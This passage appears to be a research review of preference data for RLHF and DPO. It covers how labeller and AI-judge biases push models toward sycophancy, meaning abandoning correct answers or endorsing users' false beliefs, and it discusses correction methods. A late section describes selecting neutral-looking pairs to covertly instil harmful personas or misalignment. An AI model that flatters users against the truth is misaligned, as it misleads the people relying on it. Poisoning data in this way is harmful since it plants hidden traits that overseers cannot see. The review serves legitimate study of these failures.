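Some biases are common enough among labellers to affect the majority's choice. One is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) examined existing human preference data for this bias. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), that study found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

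Shapira and colleagues work out when training makes such a bias worse. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the reference policy's responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. The optimal policy agrees more often than the reference policy if and only if

average of exp(reward/β) over agreeing responses > average of exp(reward/β) over correcting responses

When β is large, sycophancy increases if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections. When β is small, the exponential gives great weight to the highest rewards, so a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections have a higher average reward.

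A slight preference for agreement in the labels can make a model agree with a false belief most of the time. Suppose labellers prefer agreement to correction 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.20, and the reference policy agrees with the false belief in 20% of its responses. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 7.4, so the trained policy agrees 65% of the time. If the reference policy had agreed only 1% of the time, the trained policy would agree 7% of the time. A model that already corrects the false belief consistently is therefore much less likely to end up agreeing with it.

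The researchers also trace the reward back to the labels. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, agreeing responses have the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of agreement beating correction is positive. Counting wins isn't enough to determine this. Suppose one agreeing response beats each of nine corrections 55% of the time, but beats a tenth, excellent correction only 5% of the time. The average log-odds is −0.11, so corrections have the higher average reward, even though labellers usually prefer agreement in nine of the ten comparisons.

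One study tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. It added a mistaken belief to factual questions, then had a model write 64 responses to each prompt that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. When the reward models scored these responses, those endorsing the mistake had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged a first answer with "Are you sure?"

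They then sampled several responses from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, the kept response was sycophantic more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. A version trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT version.

These experiments are good evidence that the reward determines the direction of the change, but weaker evidence about human labels or DPO. Some public preference datasets mix human labels with AI ones, so a reward model's bias may not come from people. No policy in these experiments was trained with DPO, though the theory should carry over to DPO to the extent that it reaches the same optimal policy as RLHF.

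It is less clear why labellers would reward a false belief. They may find an agreeable response kinder, or they may hold the same belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses, as it should be if shared beliefs matter. Labellers wrote their own prompts for HH-RLHF, while those for HelpSteer3 judged responses to other people's prompts. But comparing the two datasets couldn't settle the question, because they also differ in their models, instructions and filtering.

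The researchers also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents training from increasing it. In the 55% example, the penalty is 0.20, the same as the gap in the labels. They did not test this penalty, and using it would require a reliable way to detect agreement during training.

### Errors that labellers share

Checking whether labellers agree can't reveal a bias they all share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that working conditions could produce such a bias. They suggest that labellers under sustained stress, for instance from reading about abuse or suicide, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Labellers with the same contractor, schedule and material could shift in the same direction. They would still agree with one another, and a reward model trained on their labels would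 still do well on test labels from the same group.

The paper uses assumed numbers to illustrate how large the effect could be. If labellers give 20% of labels under strain, and strain raises their preference for a supportive response by 15 percentage points, the overall preference moves from 50% to 53%. This adds 0.12 to the reward gap, which at β = 0.1 would move a policy from 50% to 77% supportive responses.

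Collecting more labels doesn't remove such a shift. Correlation between labellers also means that their labels contain less information than the same number of independent labels. By a standard formula for grouped data, 1,000 labellers in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent labellers. The correlation makes the shift harder to measure precisely, but it doesn't increase the average shift.

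Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and report no test of it. Most of the evidence that data workers suffer psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from ranking chatbot responses. The risk probably varies between datasets. The HelpSteer3 team filtered out unsafe material before labelling, whereas HH-RLHF includes more than 40,000 comparisons from conversations in which workers tried to provoke harmful replies.

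HelpSteer3 contains a hint that shared working arrangements affect labels. Scale AI's labellers mostly gave firm preferences, while Translated's more often gave slight ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained their labellers differently, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving smaller differences between responses. The pattern concerns how strongly labellers stated their preferences, not which response they chose or how stressed they were.

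The proposed pilot study would look for the supportive style in Tulu 3 8B after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. It couldn't link the style to labellers being under strain, because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the new DPO comparisons. A direct test would have to compare people's labels under neutral and stressful conditions, or follow individual labellers over time using records that companies keep private.

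## What AI labels put into the model

An AI judge can label preference pairs faster and more cheaply than people can, and several of the most widely used DPO datasets depend on AI labels. The DPO loss treats AI and human labels alike, so the trained model can learn an AI judge's biases just as it can learn people's.

### UltraFeedback, step by step

Many of the experiments described so far used *UltraFeedback*, a dataset whose labels come from GPT-4. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) started with 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and others were questions designed to lead a model to repeat falsehoods.

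For each prompt, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 wrote one response each. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to the much weaker Pythia-12B. It included several sizes of the same model family, so that a similar style would appear in both good and bad responses. Each model received a randomly chosen principle, such as one about honesty, to make the responses more varied.

GPT-4 then read all four responses together, along with a description of what earns each score from one to five. It rated every response on four aspects and gave its reasons. An invented example shows how such ratings become preference pairs:

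| Response | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.75 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.00 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.75 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.25 |

Four responses make six pairs, but A and C tie, which leaves five. B beats A because all four aspects count equally. If developers counted helpfulness twice, A would average 4.0 and B 3.8, and the label on that pair would flip. The labels therefore depend on how developers weight truthfulness against helpfulness, as well as on the judge's ratings.

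The full dataset has 340,025 pairs, about 89% of what six pairs per prompt would give. Ties probably account for most of the missing pairs.

Cui and colleagues also had GPT-4 give each response a single overall score, one response at a time. Reward models trained on these scores predicted human choices correctly 69.9% of the time over four datasets, compared with 71.0% for models trained on the aspect scores. The difference may arise because rating separate aspects is more precise, or because GPT-4 may apply a steadier standard when it sees the responses side by side, as it did when scoring aspects.

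### The people behind the judge

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles, and the judge decides which of two responses fits a given principle better. Lambert classes the method as a form of AI feedback. The written principles let people inspect some of the developers' values, but the judge still has to interpret the principles.

When GPT-4 is the judge, its judgements of which answers are helpful come partly from OpenAI's labellers and the instructions they followed, because OpenAI trained it with RLHF. An AI-labelled dataset therefore still depends indirectly on human preferences, and the people who use the dataset usually know little about whose preferences those were.

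A chat model that has been through instruction and preference training may be a poor judge for people whose tastes differ from those of the original labellers. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) compares the average hidden vectors that models produce for chosen and rejected responses. On common preference datasets, the two averages moved further apart after this training. On PRISM, a dataset of preferences from culturally diverse people, they were distinct in the pretrained model but much closer or indistinguishable afterwards. The distance between two averages is only indirect evidence about a model's labels.

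AI judges can still agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of responses, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, and two students agreed with each other 55% to 58% of the time. Ties were allowed, so guessing would produce 33% agreement. On reasoning tasks, GPT-4 recorded more losses for the researchers' own models than the students did, and when an expert checked the answers, the results were closer to the students' verdicts than to GPT-4's.

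Agreement rates don't show whether a judge's errors all point the same way. A judge that always predicts the majority's choice also hides disagreement among people, much as filtering human labels does.

### The same pairs with human and AI labels

To isolate the labeller's effect, researchers have to keep the prompts and responses fixed and change only the labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, did this with the Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data. They trained one set of reward models on the original human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google model. That model had been instruction-tuned but, unlike GPT-4, had not been trained with reinforcement learning.

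The researchers read off the probabilities that the judge gave to the answers "1" and "2", so a label could be 60/40 instead of all or nothing. They asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Small PaLM 2 policies then trained against each reward model, and people compared the outputs. The figures in brackets are win rates after a correction for length:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
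|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the SFT model | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human labels against the SFT model | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

None of the differences between human and AI labels in this table was statistically significant. On the harmlessness task, people rated 88% of responses harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% for the SFT model. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

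Here too, a reward model's ranking accuracy was a poor guide to the resulting policy. The policies did equally well even though the AI labels produced less accurate reward models. On held-out human choices about helpfulness, for example, the reward model trained on human labels was right 76.0% of the time and the one trained on AI labels 67.8%.

The study is still the cleanest comparison, but its models are several generations old. It also used reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether DPO would be as little affected by a change of labeller.

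### Comparing whole datasets

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, did use DPO. They trained Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, on 14 preference datasets in turn and averaged its scores over six kinds of skill. A selection:

| Dataset | Labeller | Pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 51.5 |
| AlpacaFarm | People | 9,686 | 56.2 |
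| AlpacaFarm | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback, overall scores | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, aspect scores | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 |

AI-labelled data performed best, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and size. The two AlpacaFarm rows come closest to a fair test of the labeller's effect. They differ by only 0.7 points, and the GPT-4 version had twice as many pairs. The two UltraFeedback rows, which used the same judge but different scoring methods, also differ by 0.7 points. The best and worst datasets in the table are 9.5 points apart, so most of that range probably has little to do with whether a person or a model supplied the labels.

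Human labels can make a model less safe. Chatbot Arena's labels come from volunteers who compare chatbots online, and training on its 2024 data cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers tend to prefer more toxic responses.

A different dataset came first in a newer comparison by Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), *When Data Is the Algorithm*, which tested five open DPO datasets with the same training settings. On a Llama 3.1 8B model, the Tülu 3 preference data raised the average over 14 benchmarks from 50.1 to 54.0, while UltraFeedback raised it to 51.4 and the human-labelled HelpSteer to 50.4. These three datasets ranked in the same order on a Qwen 2.5 model.

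HelpSteer's low position is again weak evidence about human labels, because the dataset is small and an AI judge rated 35% of its prompts as average or worse, compared with less than 25% in the other datasets.

Djuhera and colleagues also scored every pair with an independent reward model. In four of the five datasets, its scores matched the label on only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the mismatched labels may be right, since the reward model was itself trained on preference data and has biases. The researchers still used its scores, together with ratings of prompt quality and task type, to select pairs from all five datasets. Filtering by reward score alone was not enough, but the mixture selected with the combined criteria was 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 data and did better on key benchmarks.

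### Sending some pairs to people

If human labels are worth their cost on only some pairs, a developer can have people label those and an AI label the rest. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system that selects which pairs should go to people. They first collected MultiPref, the dataset of about 10,000 pairs on which labellers often disagreed. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each pair has labels from two crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

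Miranda and colleagues then trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after training on a given mixture of human and AI labels, and used it to search for the mixture with the best predicted performance. They report that the selected mixtures produced better reward models than human or AI labels alone, and that the method also worked on three other datasets in simulation. The prompts that benefited from a human label included those with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests.

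The choice of pairs seems to matter. When Lee and colleagues simply trained a reward model on both the human and AI labels for the summaries, the resulting policy beat the SFT model 71% of the time. Human labels alone gave 74%, and the difference was not significant.

### Position, length and style

Many AI judges favour a response because of its position. Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries to PaLM 2 in both orders and counted how often it picked the same position twice. The largest version did so for 18% of pairs and the smallest for 56%. In those cases, the largest usually favoured the first response, whereas the smaller ones favoured the second.

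Length bias is harder to deal with, because swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove it. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the more polished answer is the worse one. Even after averaging over both orders, the judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, while always picking the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time. The adversarial part is a worst case by design, and the same judges had a median accuracy of 89% on the easy part.

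The judges' hidden vectors often contained better information than their verdicts showed. A small classifier trained on these vectors and human labels reached 84.6% accuracy on the adversarial part. Some of this accuracy came from learning that shorter answers win there, but it was still 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. On HH-RLHF, however, the classifier was slightly less accurate than the judges' order-averaged verdicts. The researchers report that labels recovered this way improve preference training.

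Judges may also favour text that resembles their own. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the 17 generators, so about a quarter of the prompts have a response that it wrote. If GPT-4 overrates these responses, DPO pulls the policy towards GPT-4's style. This effect is hard to estimate because GPT-4 was also one of the best generators and should have won often anyway.

Judges probably have other biases besides these known ones. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to search for biases in another. The system rewrites the worse response in a pair to appeal to a suspected bias, such as a preference for novel information, and checks whether the judge makes more mistakes. Across seven open judges with up to 14 billion parameters, the rewriting raised the average error rate from 42.5% to 49.4%. The largest increase was in mathematics, at 11.1 percentage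 points. The system counted any increase in errors as confirmation of a bias, so some of the 14 to 48 biases it found per judge may be due to chance.

### How far a judge's bias reaches the policy

Position bias should do limited harm if developers shuffle the responses. The policy's training data doesn't include the order in which the judge read them, so the bias acts as random noise. Suppose a judge would prefer A to B 80% of the time on merit but decides 18% of pairs by position alone. Half of those position-based labels favour A by chance, so A wins 75% of the time overall and the reward gap falls from 1.39 to 1.08. If the judge decides 56% of pairs by position, the gap falls to 0.54. A still ranks above B in both cases.

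Length and style belong to the responses themselves, so the policy can learn to produce them. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, estimated the cost by building a known bias into a weak judge for each of three tasks. They ran DPO once with 20% clean labels and 80% labels from the biased judge, and once with clean labels throughout:

| Task | Built-in bias | Judge's agreement with clean labels | Win rate, mixed labels | Win rate, clean labels |
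|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | First position | 63.0% | 83.1% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Length | 63.1% | 71.8% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Own style | 67.1% | 57.0% | 64.5% |

The biased labels lowered scores by 7 to 10 points. The clean labels came from models, not people: a sentiment model for the film reviews and Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other two tasks. The same models also judged the results, so the table shows how well each policy suited its target judge. When GPT-6 Luna judged instead, the gap was about 5 points on both summaries and dialogue. Current judges are also much more accurate than the biased ones used here, and some of the loss must come from mistakes that a weak judge would make even without added bias.

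### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Adding some human labels to a large AI-labelled dataset does little by itself to reduce the AI judge's bias. Suppose people are indifferent to length, but the judge picks the longer answer in 70% of pairs. With 1,000 AI labels and 100 human ones, the longer answer is still preferred in 750 of 1,100 pairs, or 68%.

A better use of the 100 human-labelled pairs is to have the judge label them too. If the judge picks the longer answer in 70 pairs and people pick it in 50, the judge's bias is about 20 points. Subtracting this from the 70% in the large dataset gives 50%, which matches the human rate. Without the correction, DPO at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of a longer answer by (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800.

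Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to the DPO loss:

corrected loss = average loss on AI-labelled pairs − average of w × [ loss with AI label − loss with human label ]

The second average is over the human-labelled pairs. The weight w corrects for the possibility that those pairs came from a different generator. It is the probability that the AI dataset's generator would write the two responses, divided by the probability that the human dataset's generator would. A classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart can estimate w.

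When the two labels agree, the bracket is zero. When they disagree, it equals the reward margin m of the response that the person chose, because log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = m. Each disagreement therefore adds a constant push towards the person's choice, whereas the normal DPO gradient weakens as the margin grows. A flexible policy could keep lowering the loss by widening the margins on a few disputed pairs, so training has to stop in time. The paper's theory assumes bounded rewards, which avoids this problem.

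The theory also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds, that the policy can express the true reward, that both datasets have the same mix of prompts, and that the human data cover every kind of response in the AI data. The shortfall in reward, compared with the best policy, is then at most of the order of

[ (v/N)^(1/4) + (v × ν/n)^(1/4) + ν^(1/2) × error in w ] / (β × ε)

Here N and n are the numbers of AI and human labels, v measures how complex the policy is, and ν is how often the judge and people disagree. A better judge therefore reduces the number of human labels needed. Because the sampling terms are fourth roots, halving one takes 16 times as many labels. Under stricter conditions, the paper replaces the fourth roots with square roots, and halving a term takes only four times as many.

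A developer can't use the bound to predict how large the error will be. ε is a lower limit on the reference policy's probability for any response, and a single response with a log-probability of −40 puts it below 10⁻¹⁷. Dividing by a number that small makes the bound too loose to be useful for real text, though the formula may still show how the error changes with more data.

The correction raised the win rate to 86.8% on film reviews, 74.6% on summaries and 59.7% on dialogue. This closed 55%, 29% and 35% of the gap to clean labels, respectively. Each result comes from one trained policy, and the dialogue gain of 2.6 points is not much larger than the 1.9-point uncertainty on each score. On summaries, setting every w to 1 lowered the win rate by only 0.6 points, so most of the benefit came from the labels themselves. With 5% clean labels instead of 20%, the gain was 2.4 points according to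 Haiku and 0.4 according to GPT-6 Luna.

A second method, DIPO, corrects IPO instead. It estimates how often people would prefer the current policy's responses to the reference policy's. At each step, both policies generate new responses, the AI judge compares them, and DIPO subtracts the judge's estimated bias. It doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, but it brings text generation back into training. On summaries, it raised the win rate from 65.6% to 69.8% under Haiku and made no real difference under GPT-6 Luna.

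A variant that gives extra weight to the human labels reached 75.8% under Haiku. According to the paper, it also halves the effective KL penalty, so some of its lead may come from letting the policy move further.

### How DPO copes with wrong labels

When no good judge exists for a group of people, developers may have to accept many wrong labels. Galatolo and Beloucif tested how different losses perform with such labels. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's hidden vectors as input, to recognise the chosen responses in 500 labelled pairs. They then used the probe to label up to 50,000 more pairs. On HH-RLHF, where agreement between people is also low, the probe's labels matched the original ones only 57% to 62% of the time.

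They trained five models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the probe's labels and compared them with models trained on the original labels or on random ones. An AI judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, picked the better outputs. Averaged over the five models, with a tie counted as half a win, the probe-labelled models had these win rates:

| Opponent's labels | Dataset | DPO | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
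| Original | HH-RLHF | 31% | 62% | 43% |
| Original | Nectar | 25% | 57% | 41% |
| Original | UltraFeedback | 30% | 48% | 25% |
| Random | HH-RLHF | 52% | 54% | 74% |
| Random | Nectar | 57% | 20% | 83% |
| Random | UltraFeedback | 51% | 19% | 71% |

Switching to the probe's labels hurt DPO more than IPO or KTO on HH-RLHF and Nectar, but it hurt KTO the most on UltraFeedback. The harm to DPO is consistent with the extra weight it gives to mislabelled pairs. DPO models trained on the probe's labels were also barely better than those trained on random labels.

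Galatolo and Beloucif call IPO the most robust method, but the last two rows cast doubt on that. On Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO models trained on random labels beat those trained on the probe's labels about four times out of five. Wrong labels do little harm if a model learns little even from correct ones, so IPO's good results against the original labels may reflect poor training rather than resistance to noise.

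The probe was still useful when labels were scarce. With DPO on HH-RLHF, training on 50,000 probe labels beat training directly on the 500 original labels for four of the five models. Training directly on the original labels worked better once there were between 1,000 and 2,500 of them.

Label smoothing makes DPO less sensitive to errors. It assumes that each label is wrong with some probability s and mixes the losses for both possible labels:

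(1 − s) × [ −log σ(m) ] + s × [ −log σ(−m) ]

The best margin is then finite. It equals log((1 − s)/s), which is 2.20 at s = 0.1 and 0.41 at s = 0.4. For the smallest model on HH-RLHF, raising s from 0 to 0.4 cut the probe-labelled model's losses from 63% to 33% of comparisons. Its wins rose only from 17% to 25%, while ties rose from 20% to 42%.

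## Traits passed on by pairs that look neutral

The Olmo 3 preference pairs raised the model's benchmark scores but also made it much more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced the change to the DPO stage. Hardly anything in the pairs resembles this behaviour. The most likely source is the difference between the two models that wrote most of the responses.

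### The two-turn test

The researchers asked each model multiple-choice questions from MMLU and then challenged its answers. They used 11 challenges, from a mild "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The test covers 1,000 questions that all 49 models in the study answered correctly at first, so every changed answer went from right to wrong. Only 1,032 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions qualified, and they tend to be about simple facts. A model's sycophancy rate is the share of answers it changed, averaged over the 11 challenges.

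| After this stage | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 7.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.0% | 5.3% |

Both families use the same three stages, but DPO raised the rate only in Olmo 3. Tülu 3's pairs came from many models, and a GPT model judged them. About half of Olmo 3's pairs are the delta learning pairs, in which the preferred response always comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. Training on this half alone gave a rate of 38.1%, compared with 21.1% for the judged half.

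Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts, replaced the responses with ones from the two Qwen models, and ran DPO again. The rate rose to 27.0%, so the prompts don't explain the difference.

### The generators' own rates

On the same test, Qwen3 32B changed 13.6% of its answers and Qwen3 0.6B only 0.6%. To see whether this gap matters, the researchers trained 15 versions of Olmo 3 on responses from different pairs of generators. They drew on nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families and always paired two from the same family. A selection:

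| Chosen responses from | Rejected responses from | Generators' rates | Trained model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 13.6%, 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 32B | 0.6%, 13.6% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4%, 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1%, 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 4B | 5.3%, 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | 6.7%, 5.3% | 6.6% |

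(The paper's main text gives 35% for the first row, and its full results give 38.1%.)

The researchers predicted the trained model's rate from the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen generator's rate to the rejected generator's. This accounted for 76% of the variation between the trained models (R² = 0.76). The trained model's rate was roughly four points higher for each doubling of the ratio.

This is expected because DPO's best implicit reward is the logarithm of the frequency ratio. If users objected in the training prompts, a changed answer would be about 23 times as common in the chosen responses as in the rejected ones (13.6/0.6). For an unchanged answer, the ratio would be 0.87 (86.4/99.4). The reward for changing the answer would therefore be higher by log(23/0.87), or about 3.3, even though both generators usually keep their answers. Blank and colleagues use only the first ratio,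 which is a good approximation when both generators rarely change their answers.

However, the formula applies to one prompt at a time, and the real dataset has almost no prompts in which a user objects. For the formula to matter here, the network has to learn from other prompts how Qwen3 32B differs from Qwen3 0.6B in general, and then apply that to a situation the pairs don't cover. The formula can suggest the direction of the change, but not its size.

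### How much the correlation establishes

The generators differ in much more than sycophancy. In most of these families the larger model has the higher sycophancy rate, so something else that comes with size could be affecting the trained model. In the last four rows of the table the smaller model is the more sycophantic one, and the results are mixed. The trained model's rate followed the generators' sycophancy with the OLMo 2 generators, but it followed their size with Qwen3 14B and 4B, and by a wider margin.

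The correlation also depends heavily on Qwen3 0.6B, whose very low rate produces all the extreme ratios. Without the pairs that include it, the published rates give an R² of only about 0.2. Some of that drop is expected, because the remaining ratios cover a much narrower range.

Reversing the labels is a real experiment, but it reverses every difference between the two generators at once. It also damaged the model. After training with Qwen3 0.6B's answers as chosen and Qwen3 32B's as rejected, accuracy on the full MMLU test fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because the 16-token limit cut off the model's long answers. The 0.6% rate therefore doesn't describe an improved model that defends correct answers.

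In another six challenges, the user names a particular wrong option, as in "No, the answer is B."

| Model | No alternative named | Wrong option named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.6% | 54.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO on the Qwen pairs | 27.0% | 59.7% |

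Olmo 3 already gave way almost every time after SFT, so DPO could hardly raise the rate. Tülu 3's rate could have risen, but it fell. The paper argues that the choice of challenges doesn't affect its findings because the ranking of models stays mostly the same, but for Tülu 3 the choice reverses the direction of DPO's effect.

This result is consistent with the frequency account, since the two Qwen generators have similar rates on these challenges and the smaller one's is slightly higher. It fits less well with the idea that DPO transferred a general tendency to agree. The clear increase is in how often the model drops an answer after an objection that offers no replacement. Several of those objections include an instruction to correct the answer, and Qwen3 0.6B may keep its answers because it handles such follow-up instructions poorly. Some of the increase could therefore come from better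 instruction following, even though it leads to a bad result in this test.

### Imitation and other preference losses

A model that imitated Qwen3 32B perfectly would change 13.6% of its answers, barely more than Olmo 3 did after SFT. Imitating the chosen responses limits a model to the rate of their generator, while DPO trains on the difference between chosen and rejected responses and can push the model past both generators. After DPO on the Qwen pairs, the model changed its answers at nearly three times the rate of Qwen3 32B, which generated the chosen responses. DPO overshot in the same way with the bold headings.

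To test whether the comparison matters, the researchers trained the SFT version of Olmo 3 on the full dataset with other losses. The first row uses only the chosen responses:

| Training | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% |
| DPO | 31.6% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% |
| KTO | 33.6% |
| SimPO | 39.2% |
| IPO | 42.4% |
| ORPO | 44.1% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% |

SFT raised the rate from its starting value of 12.5% by less than half as much as DPO did. The six alternatives to DPO all raised it by at least as much as DPO. APO, or anchored preference optimisation, is a family of losses that control whether the chosen response becomes more or less probable. SimPO and ORPO use no reference policy and KTO doesn't need pairs, so the effect doesn't depend on either. DPO and the six alternatives all raise the probability of some responses relative to others.

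The order within the table means little, because learning rates and other settings differed. The APO-Down model gave no readable answer in nearly half of the second turns. For IPO, the paper cites a different method with the same initials, so it is unclear whether the IPO row refers to identity preference optimisation.

### Looking for the responsible pairs

Only 4% of the dataset's roughly 260,000 examples are multi-turn conversations. Blank and colleagues searched these for users correcting the model and found 11 cases that concerned facts. In these, the user typically asked for missing facts, and both the chosen and the rejected response supplied them.

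Sycophancy could also enter through single-turn prompts if the labels favoured responses that endorse the user's beliefs, a route that Shapira and colleagues analysed for human labels. The researchers had an AI judge, Sonnet 5, rate every pair without telling it which response was chosen. About 6% of chosen responses and 6% of rejected ones endorsed a belief the user held. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed the user's belief, it was the chosen one 87.3% of the time if the belief was true and 10.6% if it was false. On this evidence the pairs reward accuracy, but the model still became worse at defending correct answers.

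The researchers then tried to filter out the training pairs responsible. They measured how DPO had changed the network's hidden vectors on the test questions, and looked for pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differed in the same direction. Removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs had little effect, whereas in earlier work removing 30,000 had reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63%.

Training on random samples of the Qwen pairs helps to explain the failure:

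| Number of pairs | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| All, about 125,000 | 38.1% |

A random 75,000 pairs are enough to reach the same rate as the full Olmo 3 dataset, so a filter that keeps most of the dataset can't help much unless the pairs it removes matter far more than average. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, though a better filter might still find structure that this one missed.

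The paper's advice is to choose generators with similar sycophancy rates, or to let a judge select responses from a large pool. Tülu 3's result supports the second option, though nobody has measured its generators' sycophancy rates. The study covers one behaviour in multiple-choice questions. All the trained models came from two open families and had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models may react differently.

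### Selecting ordinary pairs to create a trait

The Qwen pairs carried their trait by accident. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) showed that someone can also pass on a trait deliberately, without writing or relabelling any responses. They selected subsets of existing preference datasets, and models trained on those subsets acquired traits unrelated to the pairs' apparent content. These included a preference for a certain animal, a harmful persona, and replying in a language that, according to the paper, was absent from the training data.

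Pairs that look neutral can pass on a trait because almost any pair has a tiny association, positive or negative, with almost any trait. These associations largely cancel out in a normal dataset, but they add up in a subset chosen for associations in one direction. The researchers removed examples that openly related to the target, according to Syla and Li (2026), whose lecture notes have the same title as the paper. Reading the remaining pairs one by one would reveal little.

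The effect also appears in models other than the one used to select the pairs. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) repeated the experiment with sycophancy and with misalignment in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. Five models showed more of the trait after training on the selected pairs than after training on random pairs.

Blank and colleagues tried this kind of selection on Olmo 3's Qwen pairs, hoping to find an especially sycophantic subset. Training on the 25,000 selected pairs raised sycophancy by less than three points compared with a random 25,000, and the selection made no difference with Olmo 3's own training settings. The selection worked on an older dataset built without delta learning. This fits the idea that the trait is already present throughout the Qwen pairs, so choosing among them adds little.

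In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that, with selected pairs, a larger β in the DPO loss made the hidden trait stronger, and a small enough β left almost none of it. A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference policy, which sounds like a sensible defence but had the opposite effect in this study.

This need not contradict the frequency formula, in which a small β amplifies every difference between chosen and rejected responses. The formula describes the best policy on the prompts in the data, while a hidden trait appears on other prompts. Feng and colleagues suggest that a tightly constrained model can't memorise individual pairs and must fit them with a simple overall change, which may be the trait. They tested mostly simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, and suspect that complex traits behave differently. Their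 result still means that the same dataset can be nearly harmless in one training run and not in another, so checking the data alone isn't enough.

Developers routinely select preference pairs by criteria such as length or reward score. None of these papers tests whether such well-meant filters have similar side effects.

### A judge's trait in its choices

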